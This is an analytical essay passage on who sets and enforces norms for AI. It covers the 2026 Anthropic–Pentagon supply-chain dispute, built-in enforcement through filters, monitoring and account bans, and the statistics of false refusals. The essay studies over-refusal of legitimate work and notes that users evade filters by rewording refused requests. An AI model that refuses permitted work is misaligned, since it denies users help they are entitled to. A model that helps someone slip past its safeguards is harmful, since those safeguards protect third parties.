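If only the cheated customer boycotts the shopkeeper, he gains 10 from cheating, loses 6 and comes out ahead. If both customers boycott him, he loses 12 and would have done better to be honest. But a boycott also leaves each customer worse off, say by 1, because the next shop is further away. Neither will boycott if she expects the other to keep buying, since one boycott alone doesn't stop the cheating.

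The customers may also disagree about what cheating is, as when one thinks a late delivery is a breach of faith and the other thinks it is bad luck. They need what Hadfield and Weingast call a classification institution, which gives everyone in the group the same standard for which conduct is wrongful. It could be a court, a council of elders, or custom. Once both customers follow the same classification and each expects the other to act on it, the merchant stops cheating and the boycotts rarely happen.

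It is harder to explain why a customer would join a boycott over a wrong done to someone else. Hadfield and Weingast suggest that she joins to show that she still supports the arrangement, which would collapse if people thought the others had given up on it. Other researchers think that people simply like to see wrongdoers punished, or that those who don't help punish them are punished too.

A classification institution can't force people to help enforce its rulings, so it has to be worth following. In the model, its rulings must be stable, clear and general, and it must be neutral and reason impersonally. If its rulings were erratic, nobody could predict what others would punish. If they always favoured the same family, everyone else would stop making the effort to uphold them. Because the institution depends on their help, ordinary people have some control over those who make the rules.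 The same is true of a modern state, whose laws can't be enforced if police won't arrest, prosecutors won't prosecute and judges won't convict.

A gatekeeper can escape this control. Suppose the merchant runs his business on an AI system and would lose 12 without it. The system's supplier can then deter him without either customer's help, so its rules can be vague, changeable or biased and still work. The supplier's advantage shrinks if the merchant can easily switch to another supplier.

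Hadfield has since applied the model to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a person's behalf. If agents hire, buy and process insurance claims, they will also make many of the small decisions by which people now uphold norms, such as whether to deal with a firm that cheats. She doubts that developers can prepare agents for this by building in a fixed list of values or laws, because norms change and depend on the setting. Agents would instead need "normative competence", the ability to notice social sanctions, work out which conduct prompted them and adjust. They would also need a reason to help enforce norms, and institutions that can classify conduct fast enough for machines to use the results.

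The proposal still relies on a crowd to enforce norms, but copies of one company's agent are less independent of one another than human shoppers are, and a single update might change how all of them respond to a boycott.

### Weak rules and selective enforcers

Some cases are hard to classify as either norm-setting or enforcement. An association of engineers that adopts a code of conduct but can't fine or expel anyone has still set a norm if engineers expect one another to follow the code. Others may enforce it, as when an employer dismisses an engineer for breaching the code or a court uses it to decide whether someone was negligent. The association's power depends on how many others adopt its standard. Similarly, the scale for rating jailbreaks that Anthropic and three other companies began drafting in June would gain force if the Commerce Department used it to decide when to restrict a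 model.

A rule that nobody enforces may be dead. If people break it openly and no one objects, it remains on the books but is no longer a norm. Hart thought a legal system could survive some dead rules as long as people obeyed most of the others. But an unenforced rule is dangerous if an official can revive it at will, because anyone who has been ignoring it could then be punished. The Biden-era control on exporting model weights was unenforced but could be revived until the government removed it in November 2026.

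An enforcer can also change a rule's effect without amending it, by choosing whom to punish. Suppose an agency limits how much computing power a firm may rent, and all 1,000 firms in the industry exceed the limit. The agency fines ten of them, all from the 50 that have publicly criticised it. A critic then has a 20% chance of a fine, and other firms have none. In practice the rule will restrict speech, because firms will learn to keep quiet but go on renting as much computing power as before.

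Hart used a game to explain the difference between misapplying a rule and replacing it. A scorer whose decisions are final will sometimes get one wrong, but the players are still playing the same game as long as everyone, including the scorer, accepts the scoring rule as the standard. If the scorer stops trying to apply the rule, the players are playing a different game, which Hart called "scorer's discretion". Likewise, a few odd decisions by a developer or an agency may be mistakes. But if decisions regularly depend on something the rule doesn't mention, such as whether someone has criticized the agency, that suggests there is a new rule.

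Selective enforcement can also be sensible or even popular. Police who can't catch every speeding driver may reasonably concentrate on those near schools. But doing so changes the rule in practice for drivers elsewhere, without a vote by the legislature.

### Whether enforcement can be neutral

An enforcer might reply that it only carries out what others decided. A speed camera comes close to this, since it photographs a judge as readily as a plumber. But someone chose the road, the speed that triggers the camera and the size of the fine. These choices decide how much the limit matters and who feels it most:

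*expected penalty = chance of detection × size of the penalty*

Suppose a rule against using AI to break into computers carries a fine of $1 million. A firm that uses a hosted model has a 50% chance of getting caught, because the developer keeps logs. A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own machines has a 5% chance. The first firm's expected penalty is $500,000, ten times the second's $50,000, although nobody intended the rule to favour open-weight models.

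Catching everyone who breaks a law can make it stricter than legislators intended. They may, for example, set a speed limit of 70 expecting police to ignore anyone driving at 74. Automatic refusals by an AI system raise the same problem.

Enforcing a norm therefore always affects that norm, if only by giving it more or less weight. Enforcement can still be neutral between people, and this is easier to check. A reviewer can compare what happened to two people who did the same thing, only one of whom the enforcer likes.

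### Two limits in a Pentagon contract

All these questions came up in 2026 in a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had a version called Claude Gov. Claude Gov's usage policy allowed work that ordinary customers can't do, including offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

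These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical way to stop it. The Pentagon did not treat the limits as a danger at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and make Claude available to it "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass domestic surveillance. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for the former and that surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. For example, an agency may lawfully hold many separate records about a person, and AI could make it easy to combine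 such records for everyone in the country.

On 9 January, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services, extending to all suppliers a demand he had made of one company. According to WFMD, a Pentagon spokesman said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The Pentagon and the company thus said they opposed roughly the same uses, but they disagreed about whether a supplier could forbid them, and perhaps about borderline cases, such as a weapon that a person switches on but does not aim.

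At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until five o'clock on the 27th to accept. If it did not, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep possible saboteurs out of military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to the military and the second that it was essential. Amodei refused on the 26th.

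### The designation

President Trump announced on social media on 27 February that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. Just over an hour later, Hegseth wrote that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have barred a firm that sold boots to the army from using Claude for its payroll.

This was the kind of punishment Hadfield and Weingast describe, though not everyone who helped carry it out did so voluntarily. The president classified Anthropic as a wrongdoer, and agencies and contractors were supposed to shun it. Agencies did so within days, some because of the post alone. Other people rejected the classification. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting the company from employees of its rivals OpenAI and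 Google, retired senior officers, Catholic theologians and 149 former judges.

Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March. It relied on a four-page memo in which Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The email makes it hard to believe that he saw Anthropic as a saboteur.

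### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth had used two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. The outcome has depended largely on a difference in the statutes' wording. The first, section 3252 of Title 10, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, while the second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), refers to "any person".

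In April, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while it considered the case. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military during a conflict. The California court had blocked the wider ban. MeriTalk reported that Anthropic could therefore keep working with other agencies, and that defence contractors could use Claude outside their Pentagon work.

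On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on almost everything. It held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and the Fifth by denying it a hearing beforehand. It also found that Anthropic was not a supply-chain risk under section 3252. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people can't fully inspect. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust the company. The court accepted that the Pentagon may still choose any AI supplier it likes.

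The D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The majority held that a supplier can be a risk without intending harm. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought FASCSA required malicious intent, as section 3252 does.

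At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, worried that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. A commander could reasonably share this worry, but it applies to every large AI model, so it doesn't explain why the Pentagon should exclude only this one.

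The two courts also described the same events differently. The majority in Washington relied on an occasion when Claude refused to answer government researchers. The California court noted that the researchers, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, were using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had helped solve the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery. The majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. The California court had found that Anthropic can't update a deployed model like ordinary software and has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it.

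The courts disagreed about the reason for the designation. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the majority attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and saw no connection with the company's public advocacy. That is hard to reconcile with Michael's memo, in which he wrote that the risk grew when Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. But the refusal came first and might have been enough to prompt the designation without the criticism.

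On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision on the request had become public by early December.

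Only one of the two designations is currently in force. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could use FASCSA in the same way against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with military needs. This would let the Pentagon put pressure on any developer with a usage policy, although the order covers only a supplier's Pentagon contracts.

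The appeal may also have come too late to matter much in practice. In March, the Pentagon gave its departments 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. That deadline passed on 1 September, more than three weeks before the D.C. Circuit ruled. The work took a little longer than planned, and *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes its last stage. Even if Anthropic wins the rehearing, its former users will have moved to other suppliers, and it can't make the Pentagon come back.

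### Who set the norms and who enforced them

| Stage | Norm-setter | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts until autumn 2025 | Anthropic, with the Pentagon's agreement | The Pentagon, policing itself |
| 9 January 2026: "any lawful use" | Hegseth | Pentagon contracting officials |
| 27 February: government ban and boycott | Trump and Hegseth | Federal agencies and contractors |
| 3 March: designation | Congress, as Hegseth interpreted two statutes | Pentagon contracting officials |
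| 27 August: California ruling | Congress and the Constitution, as the court interpreted them | The court, by injunction |
| 25 September: Washington ruling | Congress, as the court interpreted FASCSA | Pentagon contracting officials |

Anthropic set a norm only at the first stage, and the Pentagon had to agree to it. The company could neither see a forbidden use nor block one, though Hegseth accused it of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. It could sue the Pentagon or decline to supply the next model, but only after learning of a breach.

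The limits may still have mattered to the Pentagon. An officer who knows a contract forbids something may hesitate to do it, and a contractor's lawyers may refuse to allow it. Hegseth may also have cared about the principle. Dobrygowski (2026) argues in *Silicon Valley's Moral Posturing Is an AI Power Play* that the quarrel was over who decides what is right when the military uses AI, and never over how well or how safely Claude works.

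Comparing the Pentagon's treatment of OpenAI and Anthropic gives a rough test of whether it enforced its norm neutrally. The limits that OpenAI describes in its own Pentagon contracts sound much like what Anthropic wanted, but the Pentagon did not designate OpenAI a risk. In an internal memo, Amodei attributed the difference partly to Anthropic's failure to support Trump and dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI had just taken his customer. A less political explanation is also possible. In its July statement, quoted by Broadband Breakfast, OpenAI wrote that the role of companies like itself was "to help inform those decisions, not make them alone". If OpenAI's contracts let the Pentagon decide what counts as an autonomous weapon, the two companies wrote similar rules but differed on who would interpret them.

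### Whether a supplier or a government should decide

The government's best argument is that voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or cut the Pentagon's budget, but no citizen can vote Amodei out. After the April ruling, Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". Company limits also create practical problems. Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders once told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits, but an officer under missile attack can't wait for a company's answer. If five suppliers each wrote their own limits, an operation that used all their software would have to comply with all five sets, and any of the companies might later revise its limits or be sold.

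Anthropic's best argument is that it refused to sell something and did not give anyone orders. Hegseth himself said that he had many other vendors. The company also knows better than its customers how its models fail, and it should state those limits in the contract, as a maker of brakes should if they are unsafe above a certain speed. The word "lawful" doesn't offer much protection when the law is older than the technology and the government's own lawyers decide what it permits, often in secret. As the argument about coups showed, governments have long been restrained by the worry that the people they rely on might refuse, and a supplier's refusal preserves a little of that restraint.

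If Claude had been the only model good enough for the work, Anthropic's refusal would have come close to the veto that Hegseth complained of. But the Pentagon moved its classified work to other suppliers within about seven months, so it evidently had substitutes. The government's argument shows that elected officials should decide what the military does, but not that every company must help, or that the government may ban contractors from dealing with a company on non-defence business. Hegseth's original order included such a ban, which was its least defensible part. Keeping Claude out of the Pentagon's own systems, and out of what contractors build for them, is much closer to an ordinary choice of supplier.

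The Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause came from a memo by an appointed secretary, and Congress did not vote on it, so "elected government" also describes the rule's origin only loosely. Dobrygowski wants elected governments and the public to settle such questions instead of technology executives. Legislation on surveillance and autonomous weapons would fit that aim better than either side's contract terms. OpenAI says it would support a law on the riskiest military uses of AI.

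With a law, Congress would write the rules instead of Anthropic or Hegseth, and courts would have the final say on what they mean. A law alone would not ensure that violations are detected, because the supplier and the public cannot see the Pentagon's requests to an AI model in a classified system. Someone independent of the department, such as an inspector with the right clearance and a duty to report to Congress, would have to read the logs.

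## Enforcement built into the AI system

Anthropic could only trust the Pentagon to keep to the company's two limits. It has far more control over ordinary customers, because it can build rules from its usage policy into the software.

### From a written policy to a refusal

Suppose a usage policy forbids helping anyone break into a computer without the owner's permission, and a user asks how to get past the password on a router. Enforcement began before the model's release, when the developer trained it on sample requests with suitable answers and had people or other AI systems rate the model's own answers. Each round of training adjusted the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. As a result, the model tends to refuse requests that resemble the ones it was trained to refuse. The rule isn't written anywhere in the model, and the developer can't be sure how the model will answer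 a request unlike those in its training.

A filter adds a second check by scoring a request or an answer for how likely it is to break the rules. The system blocks anything that scores above a threshold chosen by the developer. Anthropic also reserves the right to modify answers to requests that violate its policy, according to ConductAtlas' archived copy, *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026). Users may never notice that an answer was modified, whereas they can see a refusal.

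Some filters look for exact matches. Anthropic, for example, compares uploaded files with digital fingerprints of known images of child sexual abuse. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 15,079 reports to the American clearinghouse for such material in the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from matches and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for uncatalogued images. Matches leave little room for doubt, but most rules in a usage policy have to rely on a classifier's educated guess, because no list could contain every forbidden question about a subject such as routers.

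The developer also monitors accounts over time, since twenty questions about one bank's login page may each look harmless but together suggest a harmful plan. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says the company identifies suspected violations through its own detection systems and reports from users. Anthropic may then warn the user, or suspend or close the account. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*, it bans accounts for repeated violations of the usage policy, breaches of its terms of service, and signing up from a country it doesn't serve. A banned user can log in to fill out an appeal form, which goes to the company's own Safeguards team.

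### Breaking a rule and answering for it

A driver with a dying passenger can break the speed limit and explain why afterwards. The police may let her go, a prosecutor may drop the case, or a judge may accept her excuse. If her car can't exceed the limit, none of them can make an exception for her.

The American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig made this contrast famous in the 1990s by arguing that software regulates people much as law does. *Neither East Nor West, Is Mid-West Best?* (Brownsword, 2006) quotes a passage in which he notes that a person decides whether to do what a legal norm calls for. A password leaves the user no such choice. People obey code "because one can do nothing else", and a well-designed system leaves no room for civil disobedience. Lessig also considered code an efficient way to regulate.

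An AI model's refusals work only partly like a password. A password is either right or wrong, but a user who rewords a refused request may get an answer. A hosted model's refusals are therefore a weaker barrier to people determined to break the rules than to honest users, who will often take the first refusal as final.

In *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented*, Roger Brownsword (2019), a legal scholar at King's College London, puts the tools on a scale from soft to hard. Surveillance is at the soft end. A camera makes it more likely that the police will catch a speeding driver, but the driver can still speed. At the hard end is what he calls technological management, which removes the option. Legal rules set out what people ought to do and usually attach consequences to a breach, whereas technological management determines in advance what people can do, so the question of what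 they ought to do may never come up. On this scale, account monitoring is soft and a reliable filter is hard.

Brownsword worries that people lose something when nobody can do wrong. The 2006 article starts from *A Clockwork Orange*, the novel in which the state conditions a violent teenager until he can't bear to hurt anyone. The prison chaplain objects that the boy no longer makes moral choices. Brownsword largely agrees, but he won't say that choosing evil is better than being conditioned to do good, because the boy's victims have interests too. He argues that citizens governed by ordinary rules can shape their community's moral character both by debating what the rules should be and by deciding whether to obey them, and that full technological management takes away both options.

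He considers a compromise in which regulators would use design to prevent only the acts that most seriously threaten people's basic interests and leave lesser wrongs to ordinary law. He does not reach a firm conclusion, but applied to AI, the compromise would support a hard block on instructions for making nerve gas and count against one on rude jokes about politicians.

A good reply to the chaplain is that refusing to help someone is much less intrusive than conditioning his mind. A locksmith who turns away a burglar doesn't damage the burglar's capacity for moral choice, and an AI model that won't write an abusive letter leaves the user free to write it himself. This reply weakens as people do more of their work through AI, because losing the help then comes closer to losing the ability to act. In *Legal Regulation, Technological Management and the Future of Human Agency*, Lucy (2024) thinks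 that regulation is already moving from law towards technological management, and asks whether human agency can flourish under it.

Voters sometimes refuse such technology even when it would save lives. In the 1970s, the US Department of Transportation wanted cars that would not run unless the occupants wore seat belts. It estimated that this would save 7,000 lives and prevent 340,000 injuries a year. According to Brownsword, the proposal eventually failed amid complaints about Big Brother, with members of Congress treating the car as a private space. Drivers had elected representatives who could reject the proposal, but users of a commercial AI model have no comparable body to vote on its filters.

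### Perfect enforcement

The law professor Jonathan Zittrain anticipated much of this in *Tethered Appliances, Software as Service, and Perfect Enforcement* (2008), a study of devices that stay connected to their makers after the sale. He describes a patent dispute between two makers of television recorders. In August 2006, a Texas court ordered the loser, EchoStar, to disable the recording function in all but 192,708 of the infringing machines it had placed with customers. The order, which was on hold when Zittrain wrote, might have left many owners unable to record, though they had done nothing wrong. Courts had rarely tried anything like it because they couldn't send officers into millions of homes, but EchoStar could disable the machines remotely because they regularly contacted the company for updates.

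Zittrain uses "perfect" enforcement to mean thorough enforcement, which may still be mistaken. He describes three forms, and hosted AI models allow all of them. Preemption means designing a product so that the unwanted conduct can't happen, for example with a filter. A specific injunction changes a product already in use, as the order that took Fable 5 away from its users in June 2026 did. Surveillance means using the product to report on its owner. Users of a hosted model have only a connection to it, unlike customers with a recorder, who at least have the device in their house.

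Software that enforces a rule in every case also repeats the rule's mistakes in every case. The US government once sponsored a service to help Iranians get around their government's internet censorship. To block pornography, the service rejected every web address containing "ass", including usembassy.state.gov. A police officer with the same instructions would have quickly noticed the problem.

Zittrain also values the delay between the appearance of a new kind of conduct and a decision to stop it. Film companies fought the video cassette recorder, then made a lot of money from video rentals. If they had been able to disable every machine at the start, they would have destroyed the rental business before they knew its value. Similarly, a developer that blocks every doubtful use of its model will seldom learn which uses were harmless. This argument is weak where a single mistake could kill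 thousands of people.

Countries without independent courts can also easily adopt tools for thorough enforcement. Skype's Chinese partner agreed to censor words such as "Dalai Lama" in the Chinese version's text messages. Since only Skype could change the program, users couldn't remove the filter.

Other scholars want more enforcement through design because they consider it more effective or less discriminatory. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2010) lists Neal Katyal, Elizabeth Joh and Edward Cheng among them. Zittrain himself accepts that a traffic camera may be fairer than a police officer, and a text filter can similarly ignore a user's name and face. But the filter still judges people by their words, and some groups have innocent reasons for using suspicious words more often than others do.

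### Why people stop reporting breaches

Most laws depend on people other than police officers to enforce them. Zittrain compares two ways to enforce a city smoking ban. The city can rely on the owners of bars and restaurants, or it can put sensitive smoke detectors in every public place and wire them to a central office. Owners who think the ban is absurd can be slow to enforce it, much as soldiers can be slow to carry out a ruler's order that they despise, whereas the detectors need almost nobody's help.

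*Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws* (Acemoglu and Jackson, 2017) models this restraint. In the model, each person chooses how far to go in a harmful activity, such as tax evasion, and then meets a randomly chosen partner. People do better with partners who behave as they do, and everyone suffers from the bad behaviour of others. A law limits the activity, and anyone caught above the limit pays a fine and has to come down to it.

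A law-abiding person gains by reporting a partner who breaks the law, because the partner then does less harm and becomes easier to work with. A lawbreaker keeps quiet, since an investigation would expose both of them. If people meet at random, it follows that:

*chance of being caught = p + (1 − p) × s*

Here *p* is the chance that the authorities discover a breach without help, and *s* is the share of people who obey the law.

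Suppose the authorities discover 10% of breaches on their own and rely on law-abiding people to report the rest. If 80% of people obey the law, a lawbreaker's chance of being caught is 82%. If legislators then tighten the law so far that only 20% still obey it, the chance falls to 28%. With less to fear, more people break the law, and fewer are left to report them. Acemoglu and Jackson conclude that an abrupt law that conflicts strongly with social norms can backfire, while tightening the law gradually may lead people to change their behaviour. They give the example of smoking bans, which they describe as spreading step by step from restaurants and cinemas to private offices.

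As evidence that reporting matters, Acemoglu and Jackson cite a 2014 survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners in which 42.2% of frauds first came to light through a tip and only 2.2% through the police or similar agencies. In their model, one bad law can also weaken others. If a law against small drug offences makes criminals of half a neighbourhood, those people will avoid the police even when they have seen a robbery.

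All this tends to keep enforceable law close to public opinion. Automatic enforcement weakens this effect by raising *p*. If the system itself detects 99% of breaches, the chance of being caught is 99.8% when 80% of people obey the rule and 99.2% when only 20% do, so public opinion barely matters. A developer that sees every request could forbid something most of its users consider harmless, and the rule would work from the first day without any reports.

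Common opinion isn't always worth protecting. Acemoglu and Jackson's example of a law that changed norms is the federal legislation against racial discrimination in the American South, which many white Southerners would never have helped to enforce. Automatic enforcement could have made such laws effective sooner, but it would have done the same for the segregation laws that came before them. Removing the restraint of common opinion therefore helps whoever writes the rules, good or bad.

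In the model, a higher chance of detection by the authorities reduces the number of lawbreakers but leads the remaining ones to go further. Only people with a strong taste for the activity still break the law, and they adjust to one another's behavior. Something similar could happen if strict filters drove the most determined users to unfiltered open-weight models, though the enforcement model wasn't built for that case.

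### What a filter blocks

High accuracy doesn't prevent a filter from blocking mostly harmless requests. Suppose a developer receives 100 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its filter catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks only 0.1% of the rest. It stops 990 harmful requests and misses 10. But 0.1% of 99,999,000 is about 100,000, so the filter also blocks about 100,000 harmless requests:

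*harmful share of what it blocks = 990 ÷ (990 + 99,999) ≈ 1%*

About 99 of every 100 people this filter flags have done nothing wrong, because harmful requests are so rare. Only a much lower rate of false alarms would change that.

The developer can move the threshold. The middle row of this table repeats the example, and the other two rows show a looser and a stricter setting, with invented error rates.

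| Threshold | Harmful requests stopped | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful share of blocked requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose (catches 90%, wrongly blocks 0.01%) | 900 | 100 | 10,000 | 8% |
| Middle (99% and 0.1%) | 990 | 10 | 100,000 | 1% |
| Strict (99.9% and 1%) | 999 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

Moving from the loose threshold to the middle one stops 90 more harmful requests and blocks 90,000 more harmless ones, or 1,000 for each harmful one stopped. The next step stops only nine more harmful requests and blocks 100,000 harmless ones for each. If a needless refusal wastes 50 cents' worth of someone's time, the cost of stopping one harmful request rises from $500 to $50,000. That is worth paying to stop a request that might have helped someone start an epidemic, but not one for an insulting poem, so a sensible developer would set different thresholds for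 different subjects.

The choice also affects who is harmed. Missed harmful requests hurt third parties, such as the owner of a hacked computer, while needless refusals affect users, some far more than others. Suppose security staff send 1% of all requests but receive half of the 100,000 false alarms, because their work resembles an attack. Then 5% of their harmless requests are refused, against 0.05% for everyone else. Complaints from legitimate defenders about high refusal rates in frontier models fit this pattern. Developers also have their own reason to prefer strictness, since a single disaster would draw more press coverage than 100,000 needless refusals.

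A filter that blocks 99% of prohibited requests offers less protection against someone who keeps trying. If each rewording had an independent 1% chance of getting through, a person who tried 100 of them would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and a skilled attacker learns from each failure. Developers therefore monitor accounts as well as single requests. If attempts were independent, a ban after the fifth would limit the person's chance of success to about 5%, provided they couldn't open another account.

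Developers seldom publish both how many harmful requests a filter catches and how many harmless ones it blocks. Anthropic gave a catch rate for the filter that ended the dispute over Fable, but not the number of harmless requests blocked, so nobody outside the company can tell which row of the table the filter resembles. A less capable model answers the blocked requests, so each false alarm does less harm.

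### Bans, appeals and unequal treatment

Account bans are better documented than single refusals. Anthropic publishes totals for each half-year, including in *Platform Security* (2025) and *System Trust and Reporting* (2025). The number of bans for late 2025 comes from Anthropic's January 2026 edition, and the number of appeals comes from a developer's article, *Anthropic Bans Can Hit Teams, APIs, and Billing Separately*.

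| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Appeals per 100 bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 5.1 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 3.6 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 3.5 |

Account bans rose almost eightfold from one half-year to the next. Software can close eleven million accounts about as easily as one million, whereas a court system would be overwhelmed if its caseload grew that fast. The totals don't show how many people were behind the accounts, since one fraudster may open thousands. A company that gains users quickly will also ban more accounts.

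Successful appeals rose even faster. Anthropic overturned 1,500 bans in the second half of 2024, 1,700 in the second half of 2025 and 42,000 in the first half of 2026. These were about 4%, 3% and 11% of appeals. The increase may reflect less precise detection, more lenient reviewers or a change in the accounts, and the figures can't separate these explanations.

These figures give only a rough idea of how many bans were wrong. Anthropic judged at least 42,000 to be mistaken, unless it reversed some out of leniency. If bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as those that were appealed, the total for early 2026 would be about 1.2 million. That is probably too high, because innocent people have more reason to appeal. But it could also be too low, because the company reviews its own decisions and some users with a good case will have given up.

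The totals don't show whether Anthropic treats users differently by language or political opinion. It deliberately treats them differently by country, since signing up from an unsupported location is a reason for a ban. To find out whether a model favours one side in politics, a researcher could send it pairs of requests that differ only in the party named, and repeat them in several languages. The samples would have to be large. If a model refused 4% of 500 requests about one party and 2% of 500 about another, the margin of error would be about two percentage points, as large as the difference. With 2,000 requests about each party, the same gap would be unlikely to arise by chance. That would show that the model treats the parties differently, but not why. The cause might be a deliberate rule, unbalanced training examples or a filter that reacts to one party's vocabulary.

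### Switching providers and correcting filters

Defenders of built-in enforcement can reply that a usage policy is easier to escape than a law. People who dislike Claude's refusals can use another company's model tomorrow, whereas escaping a statute requires moving abroad or winning an election. Zittrain's history supports this reply up to a point. When film companies introduced a new copy protection for high-definition discs, users of ordinary computers soon learned how to disable it. He concludes that restrictions that annoy users too much won't survive while they have open machines to turn to. Open-weight models now offer a similar alternative. A developer whose rules stray too far from what its customers think reasonable loses business, which restores some of the restraint that automatic enforcement removes.

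Customers' threat to leave works best against refusals they notice. It does nothing about answers the developer has quietly weakened, and it doesn't protect third parties endangered by a loose filter. Leaving is also harder for an organisation than for a person. According to the article on Anthropic's bans, a whole company can lose Claude at once, and a firm that has built its software around one model may need weeks to rebuild it around another.

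Developers can also correct a filter much faster than a legislature can amend a law. Anthropic trained and deployed its new filter for Fable within about three weeks of the government's order, and could presumably loosen it as quickly. This speed helps when a rule turns out to be foolish, as with the blocked embassy. But someone has to tell the developer about the mistake, and a user who gets a needless refusal will more often rephrase the question or give up than complain.

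The same speed lets a developer tighten a rule overnight, without prior debate or published reasons. When a court acquits a driver, the next driver can cite the decision, but when an AI company restores an account or adjusts a threshold, the next user with the same problem usually has to start again.

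## How enforcement can shift the moral order toward one group's values

Suppose nearly everyone in a country agrees that AI should not help people demean others for their religion. A cartoonist asks an AI system to draw a prophet in a ridiculous hat. Some people think the cartoon mocks an idea, while others think it demeans everyone who holds the prophet sacred. Both groups accept the norm, but the developer has to let its system draw the picture or make it refuse, and either choice applies one group's reading of the norm to everyone.

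The claim about moral order is that many such choices over time can move a society's shared expectations toward the enforcer's values, even if the society agreed on the norms beforehand. This can happen without the enforcer writing any rules or acting in bad faith, but its choices must consistently favor the same values. A filter that makes random errors, for example, annoys people of every outlook without giving any of them an advantage.

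### Behaviour, perceived norms and conviction

Enforcement can change what people do, what they think others approve of, and what they believe is right. The cartoonist's behaviour changes if he stops making cartoons of prophets because no AI system will draw them. His sense of what others approve of changes if he and his neighbours come to think most people disapprove of such cartoons. His own beliefs change only if he decides drawing them is wrong.

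A moral order consists of shared expectations, so it can shift even if no one's private convictions change. In a group of 100 people, for example, everyone might think the cartoons are acceptable but defend them in public only if they expect at least half of the others to do so. If each person guesses that 55 others would, everyone speaks up. If a series of refusals lowers that guess to 45, everyone stays silent, and the silence seems to confirm the guess. Real people differ in how much support they must expect before speaking up, so the change would usually be slower and less complete.

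In *Social Norms and Social Roles*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1996) writes that many social arrangements are fragile because they depend on norms to which people may feel little allegiance. "Norm entrepreneurs", his term for people who want to change a norm, can exploit this fragility and set off a cascade. An AI developer could set off such a cascade without meaning to. But the resulting norm would also be fragile, and might collapse once people learned what their neighbours really thought.

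### From single decisions to a general shift

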